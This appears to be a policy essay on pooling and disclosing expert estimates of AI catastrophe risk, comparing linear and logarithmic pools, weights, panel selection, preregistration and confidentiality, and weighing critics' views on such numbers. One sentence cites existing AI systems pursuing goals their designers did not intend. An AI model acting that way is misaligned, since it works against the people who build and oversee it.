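A report can't describe every choice its analysts made. One test for which to disclose is whether a defensible alternative would move the figure across a threshold that someone will use to make a decision. An alternative is defensible if a competent analyst could have chosen it before seeing the answers, because theory, a published guideline or common practice supports it. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median are all defensible, but keeping only the most reassuring expert's estimate is not.

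The earlier panel of five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If a regulator's limit is 1%, the system fails under the linear pool, which is 2.42%, and passes under the logarithmic pool, which is 0.41%. The median is exactly 1%, so under it the system passes if the limit is "at most 1%" but fails if it is "below 1%". The report must disclose which rule it used to combine the estimates, because that choice can decide whether the system passes.

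If the limit were 5% or 0.1%, the verdict would be the same under all three rules, even if the analyst left out any one expert. The rule could then go in an appendix. Many AI risk reports have no numerical limit, but their analysts can give the range of limits for which the verdict depends on the rule, which here runs from 0.41% to 2.42%. Readers can then see whether their own limit falls inside it.

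Testing one choice at a time can miss combinations that bring the estimate under the limit. Suppose each expert's figure is the product of the probabilities of two equally probable steps. Pooling the steps separately lowers the linear pool to 1.24%. Halving the weight of the 10% expert, with the other four sharing the rest of the weight, lowers it to 1.47%. Both results are still over the limit, but making both changes lowers the pool to 0.74%, which is under it. Analysts should therefore also test the most plausible pairs of changes.

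### Which choices matter most?

The table applies the test to the five-expert panel, with the choices most likely to change the verdict at the top.

| Choice | Alternative | Linear pool (2.42% as reported) | Logarithmic pool (0.41% as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling rule | Use the other rule | 0.41% | 2.42% |
| Zeros and exclusions | Leave out the highest or the lowest estimate | 0.53% or 3.03% | 0.18% or 1.02% |
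| Weights | Change the 10% expert's weight from 20% | Below 1% if the weight is under 5% | Above 1% if the weight is over 42% |
| Panel size and selection | Invite five others from a field with the same mix of views | 33% chance of 1% or less | 25% chance of more than 1% |
| Stage of pooling | Pool three equally probable steps, then multiply | 0.90% | 0.49% |
| Partition | Split "no catastrophe" into two outcomes | No change | Up to 1.8% or more |

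Exclusions come second because leaving out one expert is enough to reverse the verdict under either rule. How the analyst handles an answer of zero belongs in the same row, because under the logarithmic pool, replacing the zero with a small number could make the system pass, while leaving out the expert who gave it could make the system fail.

The experts' weights come next because a change in them has to be fairly large to matter. Performance weighting can produce changes that large. In the ice-sheet study, some experts' weights ranged from zero to one depending on which test questions were used.

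Panel size matters mainly because a small panel is more likely to miss a minority view. If a fifth of the field holds the 10% view, a panel of five has a 33% chance of including nobody who does, and then its linear pool can't be above 1%. With 20 experts, the chance of missing that view is about 1%. These figures assume that the analyst picks experts at random. An analyst who picks them deliberately can get almost any result, so a report should disclose who chose the panel, how many people declined and why.

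The last two rows depend most on the details. The logarithmic pool rises to 1.8% if three experts think continued AI progress is 99 times as likely as a slowdown and the other two think the reverse. If the ratio is nine instead of 99, the pool rises to just 0.66%. The choice of partition could easily matter most for a logarithmic pool over many outcomes, and the stage of pooling could matter most for a model with six steps. Analysts should therefore run the test on their own panel instead of copying this order.

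A good disclosure list also includes the result under a second pooling rule and the experts' individual answers. Both let readers run the test themselves, though the test doesn't rank them directly because they aren't choices that change the figure. If there is room for only one, the individual answers are more useful, because readers can calculate the second rule's result from them. The second result takes one line and helps readers who won't do the arithmetic.

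### What a disclosure could look like

For the five-expert panel, a report's summary might read: "Five experts put the yearly risk between 0.01% and 10%. Their average is 2.4%, which is above the 1% limit, but the verdict would change without the highest estimate or under another common pooling rule." The full disclosure fits in the table below, which uses invented details about the panel.

| Item | Disclosure |
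|---|---|
| Event | An incident that kills at least 1 million people within a year of the model's release, with the planned safeguards, and that would not have happened without the model |
| Result | 2.4%, above the 1% limit |
| Rule | Linear pool, because the experts' written reasons rest on rival models |
| When we chose it | We registered the plan on March 2 and received the first estimate on March 20 |
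| Other rules | Logarithmic pool 0.41%, median 1.0% |
| Weights | Equal, because we had no relevant test of accuracy. The result is below 1% if Expert 1's weight is under 5% |
| Partition | One yes-or-no question |
| Stage of pooling | Each expert gave an overall probability, so we did not pool any steps |
| Zeros and exclusions | No zeros and no exclusions. Without Expert 1 the result is 0.53%, and without Expert 5 it is 3.0% |
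| Panel | A university group chose 12 people, of whom five took part. Four were too busy and three could not get their employer's permission. One member has worked for the developer |
| Individual answers | Expert 1: 10%. Expert 2: 1%. Expert 3: 1%. Expert 4: 0.1%. Expert 5: 0.01% |
| Reasons | Appendix, by expert number |

The first row comes before pooling, because averaging experts' estimates isn't useful if they have different events in mind. It borrows from Abaluck's template, which specifies the conditions, the severity, the deadline, the place and the part the AI model must have played.

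Most of the other rows have precedents in medicine. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines on elicitation, including a widely cited one on food safety. One of the few points the guidelines agreed on was that experts should give reasons for their judgments. Bojke and colleagues also want analysts to document and justify every choice of method, record conflicts of interest, and put the details in an appendix if the main report has no room. The European food safety assessment of bisphenol A went further in one respect by printing the average beside the lowest and highest judgments.

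### Why the rule should come before the answers

An analyst who has seen the five answers can choose among three rules and decide whether to leave someone out. The possible results run from 0.18% to 3.0%, a 17-fold range, and most have a plausible justification. Even an honest analyst will probably find the arguments for a method more convincing if its result looks more sensible.

Medical researchers deal with this by registering their plans. Jiang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering an elicitation before it starts, and they suggest uploading the protocol to a public registry. An AI developer could do the same, or file a dated copy with the regulator.

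Since the linear pool is predictably higher for a rare catastrophe, the analyst should specify in the plan what evidence would lead to each rule instead of just naming one. For example, the analyst could first collect the experts' written reasons. Someone who hasn't seen the numbers would then judge whether the experts hold rival models, and the analyst would use the linear pool if they do and the logarithmic pool if they don't. If something unexpected happens, such as an expert turning out to have misread the question, the analyst should be free to depart from the plan, as long as the report gives the result both ways.

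### What can stay confidential

The report can replace the experts' names with codes, though small panels need additional precautions. The public version should also leave out some of the experts' reasons. An expert on biological weapons may explain a high estimate by describing exactly how to get around a safeguard, and an employee may mention an unannounced company model.

The regulator should still get the full reasons, the key to the codes and each expert's conflicts of interest, so that it can check the published version. Existing rules allow this. The EU's AI Office receives model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. California lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but they must explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. In Abaluck's proposal, the evaluators would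 release only their probabilities and give the regulator sealed explanations.

None of these grounds justifies withholding the pooling rule, the weights, the number of experts or the result under a second rule. Knowing that an analyst used a geometric mean does not enable anyone to build a weapon or copy a product.

In California, large developers send the state government summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI models, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Because no outside reader can notice an odd choice of method, the state agency would have to run the test itself, so it needs the individual estimates even more than the public does.

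### Would a shorter report or a standard rule be better?

People are more likely to read one sentence than a table with 12 rows, and a long list of methods can bury the important one. This is a good reason to put only the choices that pass the test in the summary and the rest in an appendix. It is a weaker reason for omitting the rest, because journalists, auditors and rival experts will read an appendix even if most people don't. If all five experts had said between 0.01% and 0.05%, no pooling rule, weighting or exclusion could push the result above 1%, and the summary could give just the range.

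A standard pooling rule may do more than disclosure to make reports comparable. If one company reports a logarithmic pool of 0.4% and another reports a linear pool of 2.4%, readers may think the second company's model is six times as dangerous, even if the two panels gave identical answers. Disclosure lets a careful reader correct for the difference, but few people will do so. California's legislature had a similar concern when it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53, although it set no standard for risk estimates.

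Health technology assessment, which helps health services decide which treatments to pay for, shows how a standard could work. Bojke and colleagues propose an equal-weight linear pool of at least five experts as the default. Analysts may use another method if they justify it and show how much the choice affects the result. Bojke and colleagues chose this default partly because it is common and simple, and they admit there is little evidence on which methods work best. They also suggest that other rules may suit panels whose members hold very different views. Most panels on AI catastrophe are divided in this way.

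A standard rule would also give companies a new reason to choose panelists for their likely answers. A company with a 1% limit would benefit from leaving out anyone likely to say 10% if the standard were a linear pool, and from inviting someone who says one in a billion if it were a logarithmic pool. Companies would no longer need to explain the rule, but it would become more important for them to disclose how they selected their panels. The best arrangement is probably a standard rule for the headline result, with the individual answers beside it and freedom to add a second result.

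### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on these estimates. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or a trusted theory, but that neither exists for extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also doubt that pooling helps, because most forecasters may share the same biases. For example, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a probability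 alone doesn't provide.

In their view, a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it gives almost no evidence of accuracy on tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

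These figures are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between those questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%. Overestimates of rare risks are therefore detectable in principle, but we can't detect them in practice for AI because there aren't 1,000 past AI catastrophes and near misses to test forecasters on.

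In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) replies that governments often regulate risks they can't measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson also thinks the components of an AI catastrophe have useful precedents. AI already outperforms people in narrow fields, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. Forecasters can use these precedents to estimate each component, then multiply the results. But the precedents are loose enough that two sensible people could still differ by a factor of ten on each component. Multiplying also brings back the question of whether to pool the experts' estimates before or after that step.

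Neither side's argument supports publishing a pooled figure alone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the individual answers and the result under a second pooling rule would show readers how little they can rely on the figure, and the experts' reasons matter more than any number. Replacing probabilities with words, as the EU Code allows, wouldn't help, since "moderate" is just as much a judgment and is harder to check. If regulators can act without a precise estimate, as Tokson argues, they may not need the pooled figure at all. A regulator who follows Tokson's recommendation to choose the policy with the best worst case needs to know which bad outcomes informed people consider credible, and why.
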